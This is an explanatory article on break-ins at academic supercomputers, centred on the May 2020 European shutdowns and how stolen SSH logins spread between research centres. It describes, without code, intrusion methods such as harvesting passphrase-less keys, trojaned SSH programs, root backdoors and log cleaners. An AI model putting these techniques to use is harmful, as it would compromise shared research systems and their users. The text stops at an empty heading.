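# Intrusions into academic supercomputers and the hijacking of public research computing

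## How academic supercomputers work and who can log in to them

Universities and national research centres run large shared computers for scientists whose calculations would take months or years on a desktop machine. This is called high-performance computing (HPC), and it uses clusters of many linked machines. A very large cluster is a supercomputer. Researchers use these systems to model the climate, predict how new materials behave and, increasingly, train AI models. Most of them log in over the internet and never see the machine. Thousands of people from hundreds of institutions may have accounts on the same system.

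Intruders have repeatedly taken over academic supercomputers. In May 2020, centres in the UK, Germany and Switzerland shut out their users after break-ins, and in 2026 intruders got into Lengau in South Africa and Fugaku in Japan. This section starts with the steps of an ordinary research job, because someone with a stolen login follows most of them too.

### One job, from application to results

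ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, is a good example because its operator publishes its user instructions and detailed statistics. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, runs it for two public research funders, EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences) and NERC (the environment). Its predecessor, ARCHER, was among the machines that closed to users in May 2020.

A doctoral student simulating a new battery material would be a typical user of ARCHER2. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025), an evaluation that EPSRC commissioned, found that materials science takes 42% of the machine's time and that postgraduates are the largest group among users whose role is on record.

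Her project first needs an allocation, which is a budget of machine time. ARCHER2 measures it in node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one of the cluster's machines for one hour. Projects commonly get time through one of eleven consortia, groups of researchers in the same field that share large allocations among their members. EPCC also allocates some time itself, which accounts for only 3% of the time used but 42% of active users, many of them students and early-career researchers. For science that NERC funds, the time is free at the point of use.

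According to ARCHER2's *Quickstart for users*, a student gets an account by registering on an administration website, entering a project code from her supervisor, picking a username and uploading the public half of an SSH key. The supervisor or project manager then approves the request. So the person who vouches for a new user is normally the head of her project, who may work hundreds of miles from the machine.

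SSH (Secure Shell) is the standard program for typing commands on a distant computer, and an SSH key is a pair of files that can replace a password. The computing team at QMUL, a London university, explains to its users that a password alone lets in anyone who guesses it, snoops on it or tricks the user out of it. To use a key, the user generates the two files on their own computer and gives the public one to the server. It doesn't matter who else sees the public file. At login, the user's computer signs a message with the private file and the server checks the signature against the public one, so the private file never has to cross the network.

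Anyone who copies that private file can log in as her, unless she has encrypted it with a passphrase. But the program that generates keys accepts an empty passphrase, and a key works equally well without one. The passphrase is used only on the user's side, so a centre can require one in its rules but has no direct way to check that users set it. ARCHER2 now requires a one-time code as well as a key, according to its connection guide, which makes the login multi-factor.

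Users connect to a supercomputer through a login node, an internet-facing machine where they prepare and submit work. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, divides a supercomputer into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. Only the access zone, which contains the login nodes, connects directly to outside networks. Login nodes are for light work such as editing files and testing programs. Dozens of people may share one at once, and they can often see which commands the others are running.

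Her files are on shared storage, a set of disks that many nodes reach over the cluster's internal network. On ARCHER2 she has a home directory and a work directory. EPCC backs up the home directory, which is available on the login nodes. The work directory has no backup and is available on both the login nodes and the compute nodes, the machines that do the calculating. ARCHER2 has 5,860 compute nodes, each with 128 processor cores, according to *ARCHER2*, a page that the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science (NCAS) keeps for its own researchers.

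To start her simulation, she writes a job script, a short text file that states how many nodes she wants, for how long, which budget to charge and which program to run. She submits it to the scheduler, which queues users' jobs and assigns them to compute nodes, so she doesn't need to log in to a compute node herself. ARCHER2 uses Slurm, a common scheduler. The script can start any program she has permission to run, including one she wrote or compiled herself, and the scheduler handles a job that mines cryptocurrency just as it handles a simulation. Herr found that half of all jobs on ARCHER2 used a single node and about seven in ten used four or fewer, although medium-sized jobs used most of the machine time.

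When her job's turn comes, the nodes run it and write the results to her work directory. She then copies them to her own computer. Barrass, Beech-Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*, estimated that between January and March 2026 users moved 3,802 terabytes off ARCHER2, about 42 terabytes a day, and 335 terabytes on to it.

### Root, and what it gives on a cluster

An ordinary user can open their own files and any that colleagues have shared. Root, the administrator account, can read and change everything on a machine, including every user's files, the logs, and the programs that handle other people's logins. An intruder with a stolen login starts as an ordinary user and must exploit a software flaw to gain root access, a step called privilege escalation.

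An intruder who gains root on a stand-alone server can mostly damage only that server, but on a cluster the damage may spread. Guo and colleagues point out that file permissions and the operating system are often all that separates one user from another, and that root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster, "depending on configuration". Shared storage is much of the reason. With most HPC file systems, the operating system of the node requesting a file enforces the rules about who may read it, and the storage servers accept the user identity that node reports. An intruder with root controls that operating system and can therefore pose as any user.

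How much an intruder with root access can reach depends on how the system is configured. ARCHER2's compute nodes have no access to the home directories, where SSH keys normally sit. An intruder with root on a compute node there could reach the work directories, but would need root on a login node, or some further step, to reach the keys. Encryption might help in principle, and Guo and colleagues describe schemes in which even an administrator can't read a user's data, but few users can count on that. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, told users in the machine's 2021 security white paper, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー*, that it did not encrypt their stored data.

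### What makes these machines attractive and hard to guard

The number of accounts is probably the biggest problem. ARCHER2 had nearly 9,400 registered users in September 2025, up from about 2,500 when the full service opened in 2021. Only about 5,750 of them had run a job in that time. Some of the other accounts have presumably expired, but a forgotten account is a good one to steal because its owner won't notice odd activity. ARCHER, the machine in use in 2020, had around 3,300 users over its life, according to ARCHER2's *Farewell to ARCHER* (2021). NERSC, which serves the US Department of Energy, had about 11,600 users from some 850 institutions and national laboratories in 46 countries, according to its *By the Numbers 2024*. About a third were graduate students and a tenth undergraduates. All these users log in from computers that the centre doesn't manage, so the supercomputer's security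 depends in part on how well they protect those computers.

Many researchers hold accounts on more than one machine. Atmospheric scientists who run the Met Office's weather and climate model through its usual workflow tools on ARCHER2 need an account on a second system, PUMA2, according to the NCAS page. Cirrus, another Edinburgh machine, uses the same website as ARCHER2 to manage logins. People who work on several machines want to move files directly between them, and the easy way is to store a private key on one machine that gives access to another. EPCC's training material *Data Analysis and Visualisation in Python on ARCHER2* says the private key should never leave the computer on which the user created it. When users ignore this advice, an intruder who gets into a home directory at one centre can find a key that gives access to a machine at another.

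A research centre with users in dozens of countries has a harder time than a bank keeping its systems on a closed private network. RIKEN's 2021 white paper describes a typical compromise. The firewall for its Fugaku supercomputer blocked incoming connections by default, except to the services on offer, which included SSH and web access. It generally allowed outgoing traffic, which researchers need to fetch software and data but an intruder can use just as easily.

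Old software is a subtler weakness. Scientists want today's result to match last year's, and they tune their programs to particular libraries and hardware. ARCHER2 therefore keeps several versions of the same packages, including two generations of VASP, the materials program that accounts for nearly a quarter of its use. An outdated simulation package does little harm by itself because it runs with the rights of an ordinary user. An outdated operating system is more dangerous because a flaw in it can give an attacker root access. Upgrading it is difficult, since a cluster's storage software usually plugs into the core of the operating system and has to match it. A major software upgrade of ARCHER2 in 2023 took three weeks. RIKEN's policy for Fugaku was to install urgent security fixes quickly but to hold the rest for planned maintenance, after weighing their effect on stability. This is reasonable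 for a machine with thousands of running jobs, but it leaves known flaws open for longer than would be acceptable on many office networks.

Operators expect a supercomputer's compute nodes to be busy, even overnight, so an unauthorised job doesn't stand out by its load as it would on a web server. Heavy computing on a login node is much easier to see. Barrass and colleagues put ARCHER2's utilisation at 94% for the first quarter of 2026. The remaining 6% of the machine is about 350 nodes, although days that EPCC sets aside for very large jobs push the utilisation figure down. An unauthorised job still has to wait in the queue, and it draws on some project's budget, which gives the project's leader a chance to spot it.

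Security tools do less on a supercomputer than they would in an office. Guo and colleagues note that most of these systems devote their resources to speed, that malware scanners built for single machines can't cope with petabytes of storage, and that scanning slows down running jobs. A centre can still look for intruders, but it has fewer ready-made tools for doing so, and its users' normal behaviour would look strange in an office.

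### Processors and GPUs

What an intruder can do with a hijacked supercomputer depends heavily on its chips. In 2020, most academic supercomputers ran on large numbers of CPUs, the general-purpose processors also found in laptops. ARCHER had 24 processor cores in each node, as EPCC's newsletter reported in *New national HPC service*. ARCHER2 also runs mainly on CPUs, with a few GPU nodes. Intruders can use hijacked CPUs to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency that thieves favour because it can be mined on ordinary processors, but CPUs are poorly suited to training large AI models.

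That work calls for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. States now build public machines around them. The UK's Isambard-AI in Bristol and Germany's JUPITER in Jülich both opened in 2025. In Japan, RIKEN (2026) announced RIKYU, a machine for AI research with 400 nodes and 1,600 GPUs on its Kobe campus, with full operation scheduled for July 2026. Such machines are compared by how many floating-point operations (FLOPs), single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication, they perform each second. At the high precision that simulations use, RIKYU performs over 64 million billion a second, against a peak of about 28 million billion for ARCHER2. Per node, RIKYU is more than thirty times as fast, and the gap widens at the lower precision that is usual in AI. An intruder who hijacks one node of such a machine therefore gets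 much more computing power than one who hijacked a node in 2020.

AI training also puts a new kind of file on shared storage, the model's weights. These are the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) give the protection of AI models as one reason to secure supercomputers, in a set of security controls published by NIST.

Whether an intruder can obtain useful computing power and whether he can obtain valuable models are separate questions. To obtain useful computing power, he needs enough nodes of the right type, for long enough before somebody notices, to do something he couldn't do cheaply elsewhere. He can obtain valuable models only if they are stored on academic machines and he can find them, read them and copy them out.

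## The shutdowns at European centres in May 2020

On Monday 11 May 2020, EPCC closed the logins to ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, and told users about a "security exploitation" on its login nodes. By the end of that week, centres in Germany and Switzerland had shut out their users too. Most of them said little about what had happened. Much of the press reported that hackers had broken in to mine cryptocurrency. There is evidence for this at some sites, but the University of Edinburgh said it was incorrect for ARCHER, and the centres in Munich and Switzerland wouldn't confirm it.

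### Day by day

Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*, wrote that Cray/HPE, ARCHER's manufacturer, found traces of an exploit on the machine after a warning from another site. EPCC let running and queued jobs continue but accepted no new ones, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). Paul (2020), in *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack*, quotes a later university statement that the incident had affected only a small number of accounts.

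On the same Monday, five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg closed: Hawk in Stuttgart, bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), JUSTUS in Ulm and BinAC in Tübingen. bwHPC, the group that coordinates them, gave users no cause beyond the title of its notice, *IT security incident*. Defense Mirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* put the peak speed of Hawk, the largest of the five, at about 26 million billion operations a second, close to that of ARCHER2 today.

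By Wednesday 13 May, EPCC was telling ARCHER users that their passwords and SSH keys would no longer work, and that they should change any they had reused elsewhere. It now believed that "several computers" had been compromised in the UK and elsewhere in Europe, according to status messages quoted on the news site of Duo, a login-security company. The same day, the security researcher Felix von Leitner claimed that a supercomputer in Barcelona had gone offline for cleaning after an attack. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics repeated the claim, and so did the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*, with the word "reportedly". Neither quoted anyone in Barcelona, so the claim is unconfirmed.

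Most of the remaining large systems closed on Thursday 14 May. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich confirmed a security incident and cut its high-performance machines off from the outside world. Data Center Dynamics reports that JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS at the Jülich research centre and Taurus at the Technical University of Dresden closed the same day. The Swiss national centre, CSCS, also closed that day, but the public heard about it only on Saturday, when CSCS (2020) announced that it had detected malicious activity and was investigating illegal access. News of a compromised cluster at the physics faculty of LMU, one of Munich's universities, came the same weekend from a blog post by Robert Helling, which Paul quoted.

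Centres closed their machines on these dates, but the break-ins happened earlier. The intruders may have been inside some of the machines for months. In the LRZ interview *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said the first hacks had come to light at the beginning of the year, though he didn't say where. The closures probably came so close together because centres were warning each other, as the tip that reached ARCHER suggests.

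Some smaller sites were also involved. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* listed NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, among the systems with reported incidents. RHRK, the university computing centre in Kaiserslautern, told users in *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020) that its HPC system was among several compromised machines. RWTH Aachen said in its *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) that, to the best of its knowledge, its cluster was unaffected. GWDG, Göttingen's computing centre, found no traces of compromise, according to its *Information* (2020), but still switched off password logins on its login servers on 15 May.

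The return dates in the table come from Simpson and colleagues, KIT (2020), CSCS, and the Bavarian government's answers to the state legislator Adjei (2020), in *IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen*. "Unclear" means neither these sources nor the press reports of May 2020 give a date.

| System | Closed | What the operator confirmed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | Misuse of a small number of accounts; no evidence of an effect on research or personal data | 21 May |
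| bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II, Karlsruhe | 11 May | A security incident | Mid-June with restrictions; without them in August |
| Hawk, Stuttgart; JUSTUS, Ulm; BinAC, Tübingen | 11 May | A security incident | Unclear |
| SuperMUC-NG, LRZ | 14 May | Someone had entered the systems and manipulated them | Unrestricted from 16 June |
| Linux Cluster, LRZ | 14 May | As for SuperMUC-NG | In stages from 8 June; unrestricted from 1 July |
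| JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS, Jülich | 14 May | A security incident | Unclear |
| Taurus, Dresden | 14 May | A security incident, according to press reports | Unclear |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | Illegal access, cause unknown | By 27 May |
| Physics cluster, LMU Munich | Reported 16–17 May | Nothing; a blog post is the source | Unclear |
| Barcelona | Claimed 13 May | Nothing | Unclear |

The BBC counted "at least a dozen" supercomputers shut down. According to Computing, Patrick Beuth of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* counted at least nine attacked in Germany alone, six of them still offline when he wrote, and said that the attackers had root access in at least one case. The totals depend on whether one counts centres or machines, and on whether one includes systems that their operators closed as a precaution. The table leaves out Isambard, a machine shared by four universities in the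 west of England and Wales. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that its operators took it offline without any evidence of an intrusion.

### What the intruders wanted

The reports of cryptocurrency mining came largely from the security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres. The team published malware samples from two incidents and described a malicious group that used stolen logins to move between academic data centres and mine cryptocurrency on their processors. According to Computing, the victims in those two incidents were in the US, Europe and China. Neither Computing nor the BBC linked either incident to a named supercomputer. On 20 May, EGI (2020) said that mining malware had affected the targeted computers "in some instances" and that there was so far no evidence that the federation's own data centres were affected, which was a more limited claim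 than most headlines made.

Cado Security, a British company that analysed the malware, wrote in a blog post quoted by Data Center Dynamics that the EGI account, "if true", made it more likely that the attackers were criminals after money than spies. Other coverage mostly dropped this caveat. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* reported Cado as saying that a single group appeared to have carried out the attacks, and had used a known Linux flaw to install software that mines Monero. SecurityWeek described the whole wave as an apparent mining campaign, though the same article reported that CSCS called the background unclear.

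The strongest evidence against a general mining campaign comes from Edinburgh, where a university spokesman said that media reports linking the ARCHER incident to mining were "incorrect". The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, carried a correction two days after it appeared. The university's denial deserves more weight than most, even though organisations do play down break-ins, because EPCC had the machine, its logs and the manufacturer's help. Mining would also have been a convenient explanation if EPCC had wanted to minimise the incident, since it is not the most embarrassing thing for a university to admit to. However, the denial covers only ARCHER, not the other centres.

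At LRZ, Kranzlmüller was less definite, calling both mining and the theft of Covid-19 research "mere theories" that he could neither exclude nor confirm. He doubted the mining theory because LRZ monitors its systems constantly and would notice a sudden rise in power consumption. This is a good argument against mining that starts up many idle processors, but a weaker one against mining through a modest job submitted to the scheduler, which would barely change the power consumption of a busy machine.

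Several affected centres told Bloomberg that the intruders had reached only the login systems, not the machines that do the computing (*Hackers target supercomputers researching Covid-19 in Switzerland, Germany, UK*, published by ThePrint). If that's right, the intruders had little to gain from mining at those centres, because heavy computing on a login node stands out quickly.

An employee at one of the centres, who wouldn't be named, reasoned instead that if the attackers hadn't touched the compute nodes, they must have wanted to steal research or slow down work on Covid-19. Some circumstantial evidence supported this. Imperial College was using ARCHER to simulate the spread of the pandemic, and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology had just won time at CSCS to study one of the coronavirus's proteins. On 13 May, in the middle of the closures, US agencies also warned that hackers affiliated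 with China were targeting Covid-19 research.

This evidence doesn't tie the intrusions to espionage. The American warning concerned organisations in the US and didn't mention the European supercomputers. The intruders' presence on login nodes is weak evidence too, because anyone with a stolen login arrives there. An intruder who planned to mine cryptocurrency would also be there if the centre caught him early.

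Kranzlmüller doubted that Covid-19 research was the target because LRZ had no major coronavirus projects when the first hacks came to light. He added that the researchers' data and algorithms are so specialised that outsiders would struggle to use them, and that scientists publish such results anyway. He said there was no evidence implicating China.

His point about timing is the best of the three. It fits with the centre's annual report, LRZ (2022), which says LRZ opened its machines to Covid-19 research in April 2020. But the timing doesn't rule out that intruders who had got in earlier for some other purpose became interested in the virus later, or that they were after different research. The argument from publication is less convincing, as a spy might well want results a few months early.

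A third possible motive is that the intruders were collecting working logins and root access to sell. This would explain why they spread so widely while centres found so little sign of what they did next. But it's a guess, and no operator's account or press report mentions supporting evidence, such as an advertisement offering access to one of these machines. Kranzlmüller didn't include resale among the theories he discussed.

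Mining is therefore the only one of these motives supported by physical traces, which are EGI's samples from two incidents. The university has ruled it out at ARCHER. The motive at LRZ and CSCS was unknown when they last described the incident. The attacks may not all have had the same motive. Cado thought one group was responsible, but Bloomberg's reporters couldn't establish that week whether the attacks were linked, and several intruders can end up with the same stolen login.

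### The investigations

Bavaria has published the most about its investigation. By early June, the state criminal police and a specialised cybercrime unit of the public prosecutor's office had opened a case on the attack on LRZ, with five of the centre's staff assisting. The investigators wanted to know who was behind the attack, what it was for, and whether the intruders had stolen or falsified data, according to LRZ's newsletter (2020).

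On 21 May, Adjei, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, sent the state government written questions about the attacks. The science ministry answered on 12 August 2020 that the culprits, their motives and their goals were still unknown. The state police were working with Germany's federal police, its federal cybersecurity office and the police of the other affected states.

The domestic intelligence service was also taking part, through its cyber centre. Its involvement is only weak evidence of foreign espionage, because the service handles attacks on systemically important institutions as well as cases in which it can't rule out a foreign state from the start.

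According to the same answers, Bavarian police recorded 13 attacks on hospitals and universities from 2017 to 2019 and identified a culprit in none of them. Most of those were ordinary malware infections. The supercomputer case had far more investigators, but it also crossed many more borders.

The ministry also knew of no theft of unpublished research data from Bavarian universities in the previous ten years. That would cover the LMU physics cluster but perhaps not LRZ, which belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences.

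The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre helped EPCC understand and recover from the incident. In Switzerland, CSCS was in contact with MELANI, the British agency's counterpart, and said on 27 May that investigations into the cause were still under way. Neither agency is a police force, so their involvement doesn't show that a criminal case was open in either country.

### What the closures cost

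ARCHER was shut for ten days. Bringing it back meant replacing every user's password and key, changing the administrators' credentials, restoring the machine's local file systems to their state before the break-in, and scanning the attached storage for tampered files. The university had announced 22 May as the return date, but EPCC reopened the machine a day early and required users to log in with both a key and a password. CSCS took up to 13 days to restore service. LRZ took 33 days to bring SuperMUC-NG back without restrictions, and 48 for the Linux Cluster.

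Karlsruhe's users waited longest for normal service. KIT reopened its two machines in mid-June, after about five weeks, but without SSH key login. This broke the automated workflows in which a program logs in by itself to submit jobs and collect results. KIT called the restrictions severe, especially for users of the larger machine, ForHLR II. Full service returned in August, about three months after the closure, along with a second login factor.

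Some machines kept running jobs during the shutdowns. SuperMUC-NG went on calculating throughout, though its users couldn't get at the results. Isambard worked through its queue until staff cleared the remaining jobs and started patching. According to Simpson and colleagues, ARCHER was 80% busy in May, compared with 83% in April and 82% in June. If EPCC includes closed days in the calculation, ten days without any jobs would have lowered the May figure to about 56%, so the queue must have been long enough to keep most of the machine busy.

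For many users, then, the loss was mainly delay, which could still be serious. A researcher often needs one result before deciding what to run next, and a doctoral student near a deadline can't do much with output stored on an inaccessible disk in Garching. The Bavarian government said that LRZ had incurred no additional costs and that no one could quantify the harm to science.

Requests to EPCC's helpdesk give a rough measure of the inconvenience to users. Self-service requests, the routine kind that users make through a website, rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May and 1,633 in June because everybody had to reset a password and upload a new key. The total for May and June was about 3,650 higher than it would have been at April's rate. The machine had around 3,300 users over its life.

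The disruption to Covid-19 research got the most attention. According to the BBC, EPCC had just installed a pandemic modelling tool on ARCHER. In the same quarter, EPCC created high-priority queues for urgent Covid-19 projects. LRZ's machines used about 60 million hours of computing time on the disease between April and the summer, including the period of the closure. Silicon UK reported that the shutdowns had disrupted this work. They must have done so to some extent, but it is hard to say how much because jobs already in the queue kept running. Epidemic modellers probably suffered more than most, because a forecast of infections loses its value within days. Switzerland's weather service, which runs its forecasts at CSCS, was unaffected.

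## How stolen logins spread from one centre to the next

The break-ins of May 2020 reached so many centres because one stolen login can lead to others. An intruder logs in to a cluster as one of its users, gains root, collects other users' logins and tries them at the next centre. Intruders did this to academic clusters as early as 2003, and in March 2026 the University of Tokyo disclosed a case that began the same way. In 2020, investigators saw some of these steps in logs and leftover files and had to infer the rest.

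### From a stolen login to root

The theft usually happens on a machine that the supercomputer centre doesn't control, such as a researcher's laptop or a server in a university department. An intruder on that machine can copy and use any private SSH key stored without a passphrase, and can record passwords as the researcher types them. Leif Nixon, a systems expert at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), spent years tracing such cases. In his talk *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon, 2013), he attributed 90% of the incidents in his community to stolen or weak SSH credentials, though this was a round number rather than a published count.

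A centre can't do much at this stage. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), the mathematician who led the University of Bath's response in 2020 points out that an administrator has a user's public key but can't find out which machines hold the private one.

The intruder then logs in as the researcher. The supercomputer checks only that the visitor has the right key or password, so the login succeeds and looks much like any other in the logs. Even an unusual location may not seem suspicious, because researchers travel. Stanford's *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* (2004), an alert from the university's security staff, lists the clues that exposed intruders there. One was a user noticing that the machine's record of her last login didn't match her memory. Another was a run of failed logins under several usernames, all from another university.

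Next the intruder needs root access, which is easier to get on a shared cluster than on most servers. Some software flaws can be exploited only by someone already logged in. Such a flaw is a minor worry on a web server with two trusted administrators. On a login node, thousands of outsiders are supposed to log in and run their own programs, so anyone with an account, including a stolen one, could exploit it.

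Administrators have disagreed about how much this matters. In 2006, a contributor to a mailing list for cluster builders argued that a cluster is a single resource and therefore a "single trust domain", whose machines needn't defend themselves against one another. Nixon (2006), in *Dealing with masquerade attacks*, replied that he used to think so too, but that intruders with stolen logins had since entered a large fraction of Swedish academic clusters. He wanted barriers inside the cluster to slow an intruder down until somebody noticed, though he didn't expect them to stop one. Both men accepted that hardening a cluster takes considerable work, so they disagreed mainly about how often strangers get in, and the record since then favours Nixon.

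Nixon said in 2013 that intruders almost always gained root through known flaws for which patches were available, or with stolen root passwords. In his account, the intruder uses the stolen login on one machine after another in the cluster until he finds one that the staff forgot to update. If the storage servers trust root on every machine that connects to them, an intruder with root on one machine can leave a program on the shared disks that gives him root on the others. Stanford reported that this had happened at other institutions.

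Bath's cluster, Balena, shows why patches arrive late. Jobs could run for up to a week, so emptying the machine for an update could take a week or more, and Bath updated it about once a year. By 2020, its version of the operating system was frozen and the company that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation.

A centre can work on its login nodes without stopping the whole machine. The Institute of Science Tokyo closed the login nodes of its TSUBAME4 supercomputer from the afternoon of 30 April 2026 until ten the next morning, according to its *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026). Running jobs continued, but users couldn't submit new ones, and queued jobs had to wait. A closure like this would give staff time to fix an urgent flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Centres also close login nodes for other repairs, so this closure may have had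 a different reason.

### From root to the next centre

With root, the intruder can read the home directories of everyone whose files the machine can reach, including any private keys in them. SSH also keeps two small files there. One lists the machines the user has connected to, and the other can hold the username and key for each. Davenport calls the pair "the answer to a villain's prayer", because the intruder finds the keys together with the addresses where they work.

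An intruder with root access doesn't need many careless users to reach other systems. If one in a hundred of ARCHER's roughly 3,300 users had left a working private key there without a passphrase, the intruder would have had about 33 keys for logging in elsewhere.

Users who protect their keys with a passphrase aren't safe either, because an intruder with root access can also replace the SSH program. Stanford found altered versions that captured usernames, passwords, private keys and passphrases and sent them to a destination the attacker chose.

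This trick works especially well at a computing centre. *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (Markoff and Bergman, 2005), a *New York Times* report on the same break-ins, explained that tens or hundreds of users at a site often share one copy of the program. An intruder who replaces that copy collects all their logins as they type them. If he alters the part that receives connections, he learns the passwords of people logging in to the cluster. If he alters the part that users run to connect elsewhere, he learns their passwords for other centres, which is how the intrusion spreads.

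Some of those passwords will also work on other supercomputers. Davenport describes how British users usually start on their university's own cluster and work up to regional and national machines. Heavy users and their research students have accounts on as many systems as they can get. An intruder can follow the same route up, or move down from a national machine into dozens of universities.

### What investigators saw in 2020, and what they inferred

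The fullest public account of one link in the 2020 wave comes from the University of Bath. The university heard about ARCHER late on 11 May, in an email whose subject line Davenport calls weak. The next afternoon, its security manager identified one account with onward access to Balena. The system administrator saw no sign that the intruders had root, but he wanted to block outgoing connections so that they could not use Balena to reach other systems, and Davenport agreed. By the following afternoon, the administrator believed Balena was compromised and took it offline.

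The university later dated the start of the attack on Balena to 3 May, eight days before ARCHER closed. Davenport told a senior colleague that there was evidence of unauthorised access, "believed to be by leapfrogging" from centres where Bath's users also had accounts. Bath only inferred this route, but the account that the security manager had found makes it a good inference.

Davenport also wrote that there was strong evidence of the attack in Germany before it reached the UK, probably through ARCHER. Nobody has said publicly where the first login was stolen. The intruders moved directly between centres, but the warning that reached ARCHER started at Jülich and passed through the German and British arms of the manufacturer, Cray.

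EGI's security team published an advisory listing the addresses from which intruders had logged in. According to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), the addresses belonged to the University of Krakow, Shanghai Jiaotong University and the China Science and Technology Network, all three of which had been compromised. The security company ESET (2021) read the same advisory as showing compromised servers in Poland, Canada and China. In *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, the technology site ZDNet instead reported that the hijacked logins belonged to universities in those three countries.

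Cado's write-up supports only the claim that intruders connected through those networks, not that they stole the logins there. A login that arrives from a hijacked machine in Krakow may use a key stolen in Munich. For the same reason, the Chinese addresses are weak evidence of the intruders' nationality.

#### The two files in Munich

The best forensic evidence of root access is a pair of hidden files found at several sites in a system directory meant for fonts. Robert Helling, a physicist and an ordinary user of an LMU Munich server, found them there and analysed them in an evening, as he describes on his blog, atdotde (2020). The first file is a small program that gives root access to anyone who runs it. The second removes a chosen user's traces from logs, and Helling recovered the names of sixteen log files it could alter.

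Neither file accounts for how the intruders first got root. Bath received a warning from one of the regional centres that the intruder had used the files to escalate privileges, but this must be partly wrong because, as Helling saw, only somebody who already had root could have installed the first file in a form that grants root. That file let the intruder return as root at any time, even if the centre had since repaired the original flaw.

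The files were also dated April 2018, two years before the discovery. Anybody with root access can change a file's date, and the ordinary configuration file next to them had the same date, so the intruder may have copied it. Helling had no access to the backups that would have settled the question.

He found the tools unsophisticated, but Cado called the log cleaner "quite subtle". Cado listed six versions of the root program and eight of the log cleaner, all from samples uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-checking service. The versions differed because the intruders had compiled the programs afresh on the machines they broke into. One of the cleaners has the same digital fingerprint as the cleaner in the warning sent to Bath, which ties the British intrusions to this set of tools. The uploads came from Germany, the UK, Switzerland and Spain. The Spanish upload is the only technical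 trace that fits the unconfirmed claim about Barcelona, but it is weak evidence, since any security researcher in Spain could have uploaded a sample.

#### The suspected kernel flaw

Much of the coverage said the intruders gained root access through CVE-2019-15666, a flaw in the Linux kernel. That claim traces back to an anonymous comment on the discussion site Slashdot, which Cado quoted. The commenter, who claimed to work in high-performance computing in the UK, wrote that the intruders might be using one or more methods, "possibly" this one. Silicon UK, reporting on Cado's analysis, put it more strongly, writing that the intruders had apparently used a known Linux flaw.

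The commenter was probably well informed, since the post appeared on a Wednesday and gave two network addresses that EGI didn't publish until the Friday. But it is much easier to find out where logins come from than which flaw an intruder exploited, because logs record logins and a careful intruder deletes the exploit.

Davenport thinks the attackers used a zero-day, a flaw for which no patch yet existed, which would rule out one catalogued in 2019. On 20 May his team still didn't know what the exploit was, so it couldn't be sure that a newer version of the operating system would fix the problem. Two days later the team reopened Balena on an updated copy of the old version. In June 2026 he said the unclassified community still didn't know what the hack was, which leaves open that security agencies do. CVE-2019-15666 is a plausible guess, but no operator has confirmed it.

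#### How the credentials were stolen

EGI's team said in an advisory, quoted in Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks*, that an attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". The team added that nobody fully understood how the attacker stole them, and that some victims, but not all, had found altered SSH programs.

The Slashdot commenter blamed private keys without passphrases, and claimed that the intruders gained root on some systems and then searched them for more such keys. On 13 May, Isambard's staff suggested that Bath disable all SSH keys because they were the likely means of spread. Bath had no evidence that anyone had installed a password recorder on Balena, though Davenport notes that this is hard to rule out.

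There is direct evidence of altered programs at some sites, but the copying of unprotected keys is an inference. It is a strong one because it explains how the intruders moved on from places where the SSH program was intact. Direct evidence would be hard to find, since reading a file leaves little trace once the intruder has cleaned the logs. Centres acted on the inference without waiting for proof. The Flemish supercomputer centres had found nothing abnormal on their clusters, but VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) told users that they would all lose their existing keys on 27 May.

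#### One campaign or two

EGI described two incidents, one involving mining software and the other a pair of hidden files. According to SecurityWeek, EGI's alert said they "may or may not be correlated". Duo treated them as separate clusters of attacks, while Cado thought they were connected.

Both incidents involved logins from the same hijacked computer in Krakow, but this is weak evidence of a single intruder, because two intruders can easily exploit the same badly protected machine. The certificate on the private server that the mining software reported to is stronger evidence. The server's owner had made the certificate himself, and Cado found it on only a handful of other servers. One was a machine on the China Science and Technology Network that figured in both incidents, and another belonged to a supercomputer cluster at a well-known American university. A certificate can end up on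 unrelated machines if it comes bundled with software, but then one would expect to find it on far more than a handful.

This makes it fairly likely that the people who left the hidden files had some connection to the miners. It doesn't show that they mined at every site where they left the files, and Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage.

### Stakkato, 2003 to 2005

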